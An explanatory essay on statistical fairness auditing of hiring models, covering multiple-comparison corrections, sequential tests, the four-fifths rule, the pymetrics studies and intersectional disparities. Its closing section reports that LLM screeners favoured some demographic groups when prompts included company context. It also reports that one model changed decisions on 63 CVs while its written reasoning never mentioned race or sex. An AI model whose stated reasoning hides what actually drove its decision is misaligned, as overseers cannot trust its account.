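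The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Each of the 14 groups is then tested at a level of 0.36 percent, so the auditor will miss more real disparities. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the groups by *p*-value, the chance of seeing a disparity at least as large if none existed. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/14, the next with 2 × 0.05/14 and so on, and flags every group up to the last one that falls within its limit. The procedure is designed to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. When Bommasani and colleagues applied it to data from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring models, the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants fell from 17.6 to 10.6 percent. The positions no longer flagged may still have had adverse impact, but the evidence for it was weaker.

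To certify that every group's ratio exceeds 0.8, an auditor can test each group at the 5 percent level without any correction. If the certification is false, at least one group has a ratio of 0.8 or lower, and that group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its own test. But a good model has to pass all 14 tests. If it has an 80 percent chance of passing each one and the tests are independent, its chance of passing them all is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4 percent. With true ratios of 0.9, the auditor would need about 2,300 people per group instead of 990 to raise the chance of passing all 14 to 80 percent.

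An auditor who publishes a list of the groups that passed needs to correct for the number of groups tested, because each additional failing group is another chance for one to pass by luck. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that can handle large collections of overlapping groups. The auditor needs the model's outputs and the true outcomes for data that the developer didn't use in training. The auditor repeatedly draws samples of the same size from these data, with replacement. For each sample, the auditor measures how far every group's disparity has moved from its original value, adjusts for the size of the group, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements determines the margins for all the groups. The resulting bounds hold for every group at once with 95 percent confidence, at least in large samples.

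Cherian and Candès set a stricter standard for certificates than for warnings because they consider a false certificate more harmful than a false warning. They limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, while for warnings they limit only the expected share that are false.

They tried both on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Using records of 6,781 people, they flagged nearly every group under 25 because the tool wrongly labelled people in those groups high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. On another measure, which the tool's developer had used to defend it, they could certify that among defendants labelled high-risk, African-Americans were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than Caucasians.

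The method needs a lot of data. In one simulation, Cherian and Candès aimed for at most a 10 percent chance of issuing any false certificate, but the actual rate was 17 percent with 400 records and fell to 9.5 percent only with 1,600. In another simulation, the method certified 15 percent of the groups that should have been certified with 100 records and 71 percent with 1,600.

Two later papers address the same problem. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model if the confidence intervals for its disparities contain zero. This standard is too weak for a certificate, because an interval from a tiny sample will nearly always contain zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether disparities exceed a stated tolerance, which is closer to what an auditor needs, although it certifies that a model violates the tolerance, not that it complies. In simulations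 with 26 groups, its method found more of the real violations than a standard *t* test did, by a wider margin when the data were skewed.

No method can compensate for having no data on a group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* points out that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, so 25,000 applicants would average only about 24 per group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) argues that developers should account for results being less reliable for some groups than others when they train a model as well as when they evaluate it.

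### Testing as decisions arrive

A hiring model makes new decisions every day, so an auditor may want to repeat the test each month. Repetition raises the risk of a false alarm. If the model is fair, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, compared their method with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches of data. The ordinary tests occasionally detected an unfair model sooner, but only when their false alarm rate was above 50 percent.

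Their method treats the audit as a series of bets by an imaginary sceptic, who starts with $1. In each round, the auditor observes the model's decisions on one man and one woman and multiplies the sceptic's money by

1 + *λ*(*Y*ₘ − *Y*𝓌)

where *Y*ₘ is 1 if the model selects the man and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y*𝓌 is the same for the woman. The stake, *λ*, can depend on earlier rounds but not on the current one. With a stake of 0.2, the sceptic gains 20 percent when the model selects only the man, loses 20 percent when it selects only the woman, and otherwise breaks even.

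If the true selection rates are equal, the bets are fair and the sceptic's expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the sceptic then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and report a disparity as soon as the sceptic has $20, with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm over the entire audit.

With selection rates of 50 and 40 percent, the best fixed stake is 0.2, and the sceptic needs roughly 300 pairs of applicants to reach $20. With rates of 50 and 45 percent, the best stake is 0.1, and the sceptic needs about 1,200 pairs. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. The auditor doesn't know the gap in advance, so Chugg and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the stake as results come in, which requires somewhat more pairs.

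The auditor can also allow a tolerance by subtracting it from the difference in each round. The sceptic then splits the money between two games, one for each direction of bias, and how long the test takes depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. If some applicants were more likely than others to enter the data and those probabilities are known, the auditor can correct for this with weights, but the test becomes slower.

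A sceptic who never reaches $20 has not shown that the model is fair, since the gap may be too small to detect or the audit too short. The auditor can say only that no disparity came to light, which is similar to the wording of limited assurance.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, allow the auditor to reach a positive conclusion too. After each decision, their test compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance and a gap beyond it. It stops when one explanation fits sufficiently better, or gives no verdict if the data run out first. They tested models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of 0.05 between men and women and at most 4,000 decisions. They ran each audit 20 times:

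| Measure | True gap | Average decisions examined | Correct verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| Selection rate | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Share of actual high earners selected | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| Share of actual high earners selected | 0.020 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

The test quickly identifies a model that is far over the allowed limit, but it is often useless when the model is close to that limit. A fixed sample did better in the close cases. It was right every time for the gap of 0.075, but that sample included every available record, so it had no sampling error. Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping thresholds do not guarantee a particular error rate, so an auditor who needs a guaranteed error rate of 5 percent can't yet rely on their test. For one model with a gap of less than 0.01, the test wrongly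 found a violation in two of the 20 runs.

Sequential tests of many groups also need a correction. With 14 groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the sceptic's target from $20 to $280, which nearly doubles the wait if only one group is affected. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, studied other ways of combining the bets. Multiplying the sceptic's wealth across groups works quickly when most groups are affected, but in a simulation with 250 groups it failed to detect a problem confined to a few of them within 1,000 rounds. Averaging works better in that case. A test that splits the money equally between the two approaches does nearly as well as the better one in both situations. But this test shows only that at least one group is affected, so the auditor still has to find out which.

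### What the auditor can sign

With a large enough random sample, an auditor can support a statement like this one:

"In our opinion, the impact ratio for women was at least 0.8 among the 60,000 people whom version 4.2 of the model scored from January to June. We drew 990 women and 990 men at random. The ratio in the sample was 0.90, with a one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit of 0.83."

This result covers only the version of the model that the auditor tested, so it no longer applies if the company later alters the model. It also covers only one population. The same model could have a different ratio at another employer, where other people apply. The auditor also has to draw the random sample. If the company chooses the files, or if many applicants are missing from the data because they never stated their sex, the 95 percent confidence level is no longer reliable.

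Since computers store the decisions, the auditor might not need a sample. The PCAOB justifies sampling by the cost of examining everything, but counting 60,000 database entries costs very little if the applicants' groups are known. A full count removes sampling risk, though the auditor can still make other mistakes, such as trusting an incomplete file.

A full count, however, describes only the people counted. Harver's ratio of 0.75 for men of two or more races is exact for the eight men in its data, but it is very weak evidence of how the model would treat the next eight. To estimate that, the auditor has to treat past applicants as a sample of similar people who might apply, which again requires a confidence interval.

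## How large a difference counts, and at what level it is measured

A confidence interval shows how precisely an auditor has measured an impact ratio. Somebody still has to decide which ratio is too low and which decisions to include in the calculation. Either choice can determine whether a model passes. Financial auditors make similar choices when they decide which errors in a company's accounts are material.

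### Materiality in a company's accounts

The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its definition of materiality from the US Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the "total mix" of available information. To plan an audit, the auditor has to turn this definition into a dollar amount. A traditional rule of thumb is 5 percent of net income, or $500,000 for a company that earned $10 million.

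In 1999, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, accepted 5 percent as a starting point but warned against relying on it alone. According to Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements*, they said that no number entitles a company to ignore a known error. The nature of an error can matter more than its size. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 11* gives the example of conflicts of interest in deals with related parties. Investors might disregard a $50,000 mistake in counting inventory, but not a $50,000 overpayment to a firm owned by the chief executive's brother.

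When auditors test individual accounts, they use a lower limit, the tolerable misstatement. Suppose an auditor accepted errors of up to $500,000 in every account. The company could then overstate its stock and its customers' debts by $300,000 each, and its profit would be $600,000 too high even though neither error exceeded the limit. A lower limit for each account allows for errors that add up and errors that nobody finds. The CAQ, a US body for auditors of public companies, notes that auditors should also set a limit for individual locations or business units. A $200,000 error may be trivial for a national chain but still show that one of its shops keeps very poor records.

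When an auditor adds up the errors at the end of an audit, some may cancel. If a company overstated both its sales and its costs by $600,000, its profit is correct, but an investor checking whether sales are growing would still get the wrong answer. Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* explains that the SEC staff therefore expected auditors to consider each error separately as well as all of them together, and rejected the idea that an offsetting error can make a material error immaterial. So even in accounting, two errors that cancel in the total may both need correcting.

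The SEC staff wrote their guidance on materiality for company accounts and said they did not intend it to be definitive in other contexts (Federal Register, 1999). Anyone who applies materiality to a bias audit has to work out whose decisions count. An employer who buys a hiring model may care mainly about lawsuits, and an applicant about the chance of an interview, so a disparity too small to worry the employer may be large enough to worry the applicant.

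### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

Like the 5 percent rule for profits, the four-fifths rule uses a round number that people can apply without much thought. It often disagrees with a significance test, as these invented results for men and women show. A *z* of 1.96 or more counts as significant.

| People in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* | Below 0.8? | Significant? |
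|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.41 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 250 | 190 | 0.76 | 3.82 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 250 | 210 | 0.84 | 2.54 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 | 0.98 | 4.47 | No | Yes |

Much of the disagreement comes from sample size. If a model selects half of the men, an impact ratio of 0.8 for women becomes statistically significant at about 190 people per group, and a ratio of 0.99 at about 77,000. A small employer can therefore pass the significance test despite a large disparity, while a vendor with millions of applicants will probably fail it over a barely noticeable one.

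The usual US test for adverse impact requires both a low ratio of selection rates and a statistically significant difference between them. This protects small employers from accusations based on chance differences and large vendors from accusations based on trivial ones. But it also means that a model passes if either condition is unmet. Of the four models in the table, only the second would fail. If the third model screened 100,000 applicants of each sex, it would select 8,000 fewer women than men and still pass.

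The ratio in the four-fifths rule also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. When the auditor counts acceptances, the rule is very lenient toward a model that accepts nearly everyone. Suppose a screening model accepts 96 percent of men and 80 percent of women. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.83, so the model passes. But it rejects 4 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and a woman might reasonably care more that she is five times as likely to be rejected.

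None of these thresholds has an equivalent of the accountants' qualitative factors, though an auditor could add some to the criteria. For example, if a model's decisions change when someone switches the sex label, even a small effect could count as material because it is evidence of disparate treatment. An auditor could also borrow the idea of tolerable misstatement and test against 0.85 or 0.9 when the certified threshold is 0.8. The stricter test would allow for mistakes such as missing records, which the margin auditors already need for sampling error does not cover.

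### Why one applicant's gain does not cancel another's loss

Accountants can net some errors because the same investors bear all of them. If a company overstated its inventory by $100,000 and understated its cash by $100,000, its owners are as rich as they thought. Errors in hiring fall on different people, so wrongly accepting one woman does not compensate another whom the model wrongly rejected.

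The legal authority for treating the two cases differently is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency were provisional supervisors. To keep their posts, they first had to pass a written exam, and they failed it. The pass rate for Black candidates was 0.68 times the rate for white candidates, with a *z* of about 3.8, so the disparity was large enough to count under both thresholds.

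The four sued. About a month before the trial, the state chose whom to promote from those who had passed, and took steps to include a significant number of minority supervisors. It promoted 22.9 percent of the Black candidates and 13.5 percent of the white ones, which works out at 11 and 35 people:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
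| Won promotion after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Won promotion overall | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The overall ratio is the product of the other two, so a large advantage at the second stage more than made up for the disadvantage at the first. (The thresholds also give conflicting answers for the overall result. The white candidates' promotion rate was only 0.59 times that of the Black candidates, but *z* was just 1.7 because there were so few promotions.) Connecticut argued that the overall result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence. The agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines had used the bottom line to decide when to start enforcement action, although they said it was "not a rule of law".

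The justices rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII forbids practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race. He said Congress had never meant to let an employer discriminate against some employees merely because it treated others of the same race or sex well. He cited an earlier case about a company that would not hire mothers of preschool children, even though women held 75 to 80 percent of the jobs. The state could still try to show that its exam measured skills a supervisor needs, but it could not rely on the final promotions as a defence.

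Justice Powell argued in dissent, with some force, that disparate impact is a claim about groups. In his view, the four employees had used group pass rates to make their case, so they could hardly object when the state used group promotion rates to defend itself. He also predicted that employers would abandon tests or adopt quotas. Yellen (1982) took a middle position in *Bottom Line Defense in Title VII Actions*, criticising the ruling and proposing a modified form of the defence.

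Powell was right that the pass rates don't show which individuals were harmed. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 would have passed instead of 26, but nobody can say which of the 22 who failed would have been the extra 12. Still, whoever they were, they gained nothing from the 11 promotions, which all went to candidates who had passed. Group statistics can be good evidence that some members lost an opportunity without being evidence that other members' gains made up for it.

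For an auditor, this means a balanced set of final hires can't make up for a model that screens out too many women at the start. The case concerned successive stages in filling one kind of job. It didn't settle whether a vendor may combine results across different jobs, which also lets errors offset each other. The majority's reasoning seems to apply there too, since someone whom a model rejects for a finance job gains nothing when it recommends somebody else for a warehouse job.

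### Three studies of the same vendor

The case of pymetrics shows most clearly how much difference this makes in practice. Pymetrics is a vendor whose models score job applicants on how they play online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. To build a model for a role, the company has at least 50 of an employer's current staff play the games, then trains the model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above a cut-off, and a human recruiter is unlikely to consider the rest.

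In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) wrote that it proactively debiases "each of our algorithms" to comply with EEOC rules. Three groups of researchers have examined its record. None found an impact ratio below 0.8 in the overall results, but only one looked at each position separately.

#### The external audit

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), examined whether the company's process for building models enforced the four-fifths rule. The company funded the audit and employed four of the paper's eight authors, though the auditors say these four had no material part in the methods or results.

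According to the company's documents, a data scientist trained a model and then tested it on a "bias group" of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The impact ratio for every sex and race had to be at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. If the model failed, the data scientist looked for a different combination of game features, and the company deployed nothing until a model passed.

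In the summer of 2020, the auditors read the code and records for seven completed projects, and the data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models didn't use demographic data as an input. They then tried to cheat the test by manipulating the data on an employer's staff to produce a biased model, but none passed the test. They also found that the software would let a data scientist upload a model without testing it, though the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review it. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard.

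The auditors also checked how the company handled missing game scores. The company replaced them with the median for all players, and some racial groups had more missing scores than others. When the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", with many exclusions. By agreement, they did not examine combinations of race and sex, and they made no claims about processes that the company had customised for a client. They also left out the company's annual checks of how its models treated real applicants. This omission was important because the auditors had warned that the bias group might not resemble the people who apply for a given job, and they regarded the annual checks as the remedy.

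#### The vendor's own analysis

Researchers at pymetrics studied 60 models built for 26 employers and used on about 400,000 real applicants. The ratio of Black to white applicants' selection rates averaged 0.93. The average ratio was 0.97 for Hispanic to white applicants and 0.98 for women to men. The researchers concluded that building models to reduce disparate impact works.

These are averages over many models, so they don't show whether any single model failed. The Black–white figure came from 52 models and had a standard deviation of 0.10, so 0.8 is only 1.3 standard deviations below the average. If the ratios followed a bell curve, roughly a tenth of the models would have been below 0.8.

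#### The study of individual positions

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication, but it could not veto their findings.

The researchers first combined all the applications, then tested each position separately. For each position, they applied the usual US test, corrected for the number of positions. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

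| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share recommended, all positions combined | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

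The combined selection rates passed the four-fifths rule, as they had in the company's own analysis. But more than a quarter of applications from Black applicants were for positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, and 30.7 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Even after the correction, chance might explain the results for about four of the 82 positions.

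The gaps at the 82 positions were large, averaging about 29 percentage points. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions as often as they recommended the most successful group, another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants would have succeeded. That would have raised the combined rate for Black applicants from 52.5 to about 60 percent, slightly above the white rate, so a small minority of positions was enough to account for the entire combined gap.

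The combined gap was much too large to be due to chance. With around 150,000 applications from Black applicants and 600,000 from white applicants, *z* is about 40. An auditor who used only statistical significance would have failed the vendor without looking at individual positions, while one who used only the four-fifths rule would have passed it.

Disparities between the sexes were rarer, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. The number of people affected depended on combinations of race and sex, which the external audit had excluded. About 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 35 percent for Black men.

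#### How far the position-level results can be trusted

The test could easily miss a disparity in a position with few applicants. Suppose that 30 Black and 30 white people apply, and the model recommends 18 of the white applicants. The difference is statistically significant only if the model recommends ten or fewer of the Black applicants. At ten, the ratio of the two recommendation rates is 0.56. The average position received 2,404 applications, but only about 89 came from people who had identified themselves as Black. More than half of the 1,746 positions had no result for Black applicants at all, so they cannot be counted as passing or failing.

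Race was missing for about 60 percent of applicants, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect such data. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the missing answers, and they expect their figures to understate total adverse impact. This is surely right for the number of people affected, since the study leaves out many applicants and positions, but it is less clear for the percentages. If employers who refused to allow collection had better or worse models than the others, the 10.62 percent figure could be too high or too low.

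The researchers also applied a US standard to a global business. Most applicants who gave a country were outside the United States, and London was the most common city. Some employers used different cut-offs or several grades of recommendation, and the ratios might differ for those. The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, so it is weak evidence about models that read CVs.

The researchers could not tell how well the applicants would have done the jobs, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Their results therefore do not prove that any employer broke the law, and they don't establish a cause either. In Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guesses that some ways of playing the games are proxies for race. She adds that the employees on whom the company trained its models were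 probably not very diverse.

#### What each study supports

The three studies don't contradict one another. Each supports a different statement:

| Study | What its authors could sign |
|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | In summer 2020, the company's standard process tested its models on the company's own test group and held back those with a ratio below 0.8. |
| The vendor's own analysis | Across 52 models, the average ratio of Black to white selection rates among real applicants was 0.93. |
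| Bommasani and colleagues | Of the 772 positions we could test, 82 had adverse impact on Black applicants who stated their race. |

The external auditors examined a control, and the control worked on the data it used. An employer who read that pymetrics had passed an audit could easily have thought the finding applied to the model for its own vacancy. Bana told Smith that she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

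### Position, employer or vendor

To explain why the earlier results looked so much better, Bana gives the example of a model that favours one group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With some invented numbers, this is what an auditor would see:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 |
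| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| Combined | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined result shows no disparity. Bana says this is roughly the pattern in the data, but the published figures suggest a less symmetrical one. Only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. For the most part, large disparities in some positions seem to have been diluted by small ones in many others.

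Combining positions can also make a vendor look worse than it is. Suppose that one position is easy to get and another is hard, and that the models treat both groups identically in each:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy position | 80 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Hard position | 360 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 440 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 | 0.58 |

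Here the combined ratio of 0.58 comes entirely from where people applied, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. So a vendor whose customers' jobs attract different groups has reason to want separate results too.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors and regulators should measure adverse impact for each position. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers assess it job by job, and applicants compete with others applying for the same job. They compare a vendor's combined figures to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, with equal rates overall. New York City's guidance, however, allows a vendor to pool data from several employers.

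The employer makes the decisions and is the one applicants can sue under Title VII, but measuring by employer still allows both kinds of distortion, because the average employer in the study had 11 positions. Grouping positions by occupation can also hide adverse impact. Among management jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold, yet five of the 34 positions had adverse impact on them. The average fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

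An auditor might instead want to certify the model, since that is what the vendor sells, but a good ratio at one employer does not guarantee a good one at another, where different people apply. The company used 555 models for its 1,746 positions, and 42 of those models served more than one employer.

The case for measuring by position is therefore strong, but it has the serious drawback that smaller units have fewer people in each group, so an auditor can conclude less about them. An employer with 40 applicants for a position may never have enough data to support a certificate for that position alone. Combining results across positions is then reasonable, provided that the auditor first compares the groups within each position.

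An auditor can do this by counting the recommendations that a group lost, as Bommasani and colleagues did to get the figure of 11,513. For each position, the auditor subtracts the group's selection rate from the highest rate of any group and multiplies the difference by the number of applicants in the group. The auditor then adds up these shortfalls, giving no credit for positions where the group did well. In the warehouse and finance example, Black applicants lost 200 recommendations in finance and white applicants lost 200 in the warehouse, for a total of 400. In the example with the easy and hard positions, the total is zero. Both totals are sensible, whereas the combined ratio is wrong in both examples.

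If differences in opposite directions don't cancel, their total across positions will be above zero even for a perfectly fair model, because the model will slightly favour one group or the other in every position by chance. Bommasani and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting only positions with significant adverse impact. An auditor who wanted to include every position would have to estimate how large a total chance alone would produce. The auditor would also need a new materiality threshold, because neither the four-fifths rule nor a significance test sets a limit on the number of lost recommendations.

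## Why behaviour that depends on the input limits a certificate

Even if an auditor tests the model separately for each job, each result is an average over all the applicants for that job, and the model may treat some of them quite differently from the rest. The model will also score future applications, which the auditor could not have tested. Entries in a company's accounts vary too, but no more are added once the year is closed.

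### A ledger and a function

The ledger for a financial year is a finite list that exists before the audit starts. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, management's claims about assets and recorded transactions refer to a given date or period. An auditor with unlimited time could check whether every recorded payment happened.

A learned model is a function that gives an output for every possible input. If an application form has 30 yes-or-no questions, there are about 1.07 billion ways to fill it in, and 60,000 applicants can cover at most 0.006 percent of them. If the model reads CVs, the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. An auditor can certify the record of 60,000 past decisions, but an employer who buys the model for next year will use it on inputs that are not in that record.

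Accountants sometimes test functions, such as software that blocks any payment over $10,000 without a second approval. Like a machine learning model, this software will face inputs that nobody has seen, and auditors test such controls quite lightly. Journal of Accountancy explains that the "inherent consistency of IT processing" may allow less testing. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, quotes a PCAOB rule under which an auditor may conclude that an automated control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests.

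This is reasonable because the control has only a few branches. The auditor can try a $12,000 payment with the approval, another without it, and one of $8,000. The result for $12,000 also applies to $13,000, because a programmer wrote one rule for both. Nobody wrote the rules of a learned model, so its output for one applicant may not reliably predict its output for a similar one.

A random sample of a model's decisions estimates an average over one input distribution, the mix of inputs from which the auditor drew, so each kind of applicant counts in proportion to its share of that mix. Suppose that 2 percent of men and 2 percent of women have had a career break of more than five years, and that the model selects none of these women but half of all other applicants. The overall selection rates are then 50 percent for men and 49 percent for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.98. An auditor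 who samples 990 women will see about 20 with a long break and will probably certify the model, correctly, as meeting the four-fifths rule, even though it rejects every woman with a long break.

### Groups within groups

The usual demographic categories can hide a disparity even when every group is large:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
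| White applicants | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both races | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The impact ratio is 1 by race and 1 by sex, but it is 0.11 for Black women and for white men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker version in which the rates are 100 percent and zero. An auditor who checks the four combinations of race and sex will find the problem, but a similar pattern could exist when race and sex are combined with age, disability or religion.

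A group can be defined by requiring, excluding or ignoring each of a set of yes-or-no attributes. Ten attributes define 59,049 groups this way, and 40 define about 12 quintillion. The auditor can't require equal treatment for every possible set of people, because any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. The criteria must therefore name a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes.

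Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group in such a family is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. In that problem, a computer receives labelled examples and a family of simple rules. If some rule in the family predicts the labels better than a coin toss by a certain margin, the computer must find a rule that also does better than a coin toss, though perhaps by a smaller margin. The learning is called "agnostic" because nobody assumes that any of the rules fits the data well.

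The two problems are linked because a group with an unusual selection rate helps to predict the model's decisions. In the table, guessing that the model rejects every Black woman and selects everybody else gives the correct decision for 280 of the 400 applicants, or 70 percent. Conversely, when the model selects half of all applicants, any rule that predicts its decisions from race, sex and age better than chance identifies a group with an unusual selection rate. A method that always found such groups could therefore solve the learning problem.

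Under standard assumptions about computing, no method can do that in a reasonable time in every case, even for simple families such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

The hardness result matters little for a short list of attributes, since a laptop can check 59,049 groups one at a time. For a long list, the theorem describes the worst case, but real data are often easier, and ordinary machine learning methods regularly do well on problems that are hard in theory. The equivalence lets auditors use these methods to search for groups. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regression on US community crime data with 18 protected attributes. They found that standard training methods can produce hidden disparities of this kind, and used the search to train models with much more equal error rates.

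But these methods are better for failing a model than for certifying one. If the search finds a group, anyone can confirm the result by counting, whereas a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

Small groups remain a problem even with a perfect search. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a limit. With a limit of 0.01, the selection rate of a group that makes up 50% of the population may differ by 2 percentage points, that of a 10% group by 10 points, and that of a 1% group by any amount. They need an allowance like this because a sample contains too few members of tiny groups. With it, the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. The guarantee is useful for large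 groups, but it would not have helped the women with long career breaks.

### The text around the application

When an employer uses a language model to assess an application, the input also includes any text the employer adds, such as instructions, a company description or a job advert. Karvonen and Marks (2025) varied this text in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and found that it could create a gap between groups.

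They took real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. They tested the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results average over all four.

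With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The commercial models responded to the text about Meta as follows:

| Text in the prompt | Form of answer | Gap between Black and white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With Meta's details | Yes or no | 6 to 9 percentage points |
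| With Meta's details | Reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With Meta's details and "only accept candidates in the top 10%" | Reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

For the last row, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected almost everyone. Mistral Small 24B went from a gap of 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points on average and 15 points for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, and were generally smaller for sex than for race.

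A nine-point gap gives an impact ratio of 0.85 if the selection rates are 59 and 50 percent, but 0.53 if they are 19 and 10 percent.

An auditor would have had trouble predicting these results. The gap was about as large after the researchers removed phrases like Meta's mention of people from all backgrounds, which seem an obvious cause. The models' written reasoning didn't help either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

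Newer models show smaller gaps in studies that use plainer prompts. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to give candidates a phone interview. They used real US job postings and showed each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The prompts included the firm, job title and location. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. The four models released in 2026 favoured Black names by 0.14 to 1.60 points, and the smallest of these gaps, for GPT-5.4-mini, was not statistically significant. So a real company name and job title alone don't produce a gap close to nine points in these four models.

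In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the selection rates for Black and white candidates differed by only 0.2 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher for Black candidates. To check their method, the researchers planted disparities in some of the triage rankings. The method reliably recovered the large disparities but not the smallest.

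These results are reassuring only about the minimal prompts used, and the 2025 models had also looked fair with simple prompts. Neither study's prompts included a careers page or told the models to be highly selective, so neither study shows whether the 2025 effect persists.

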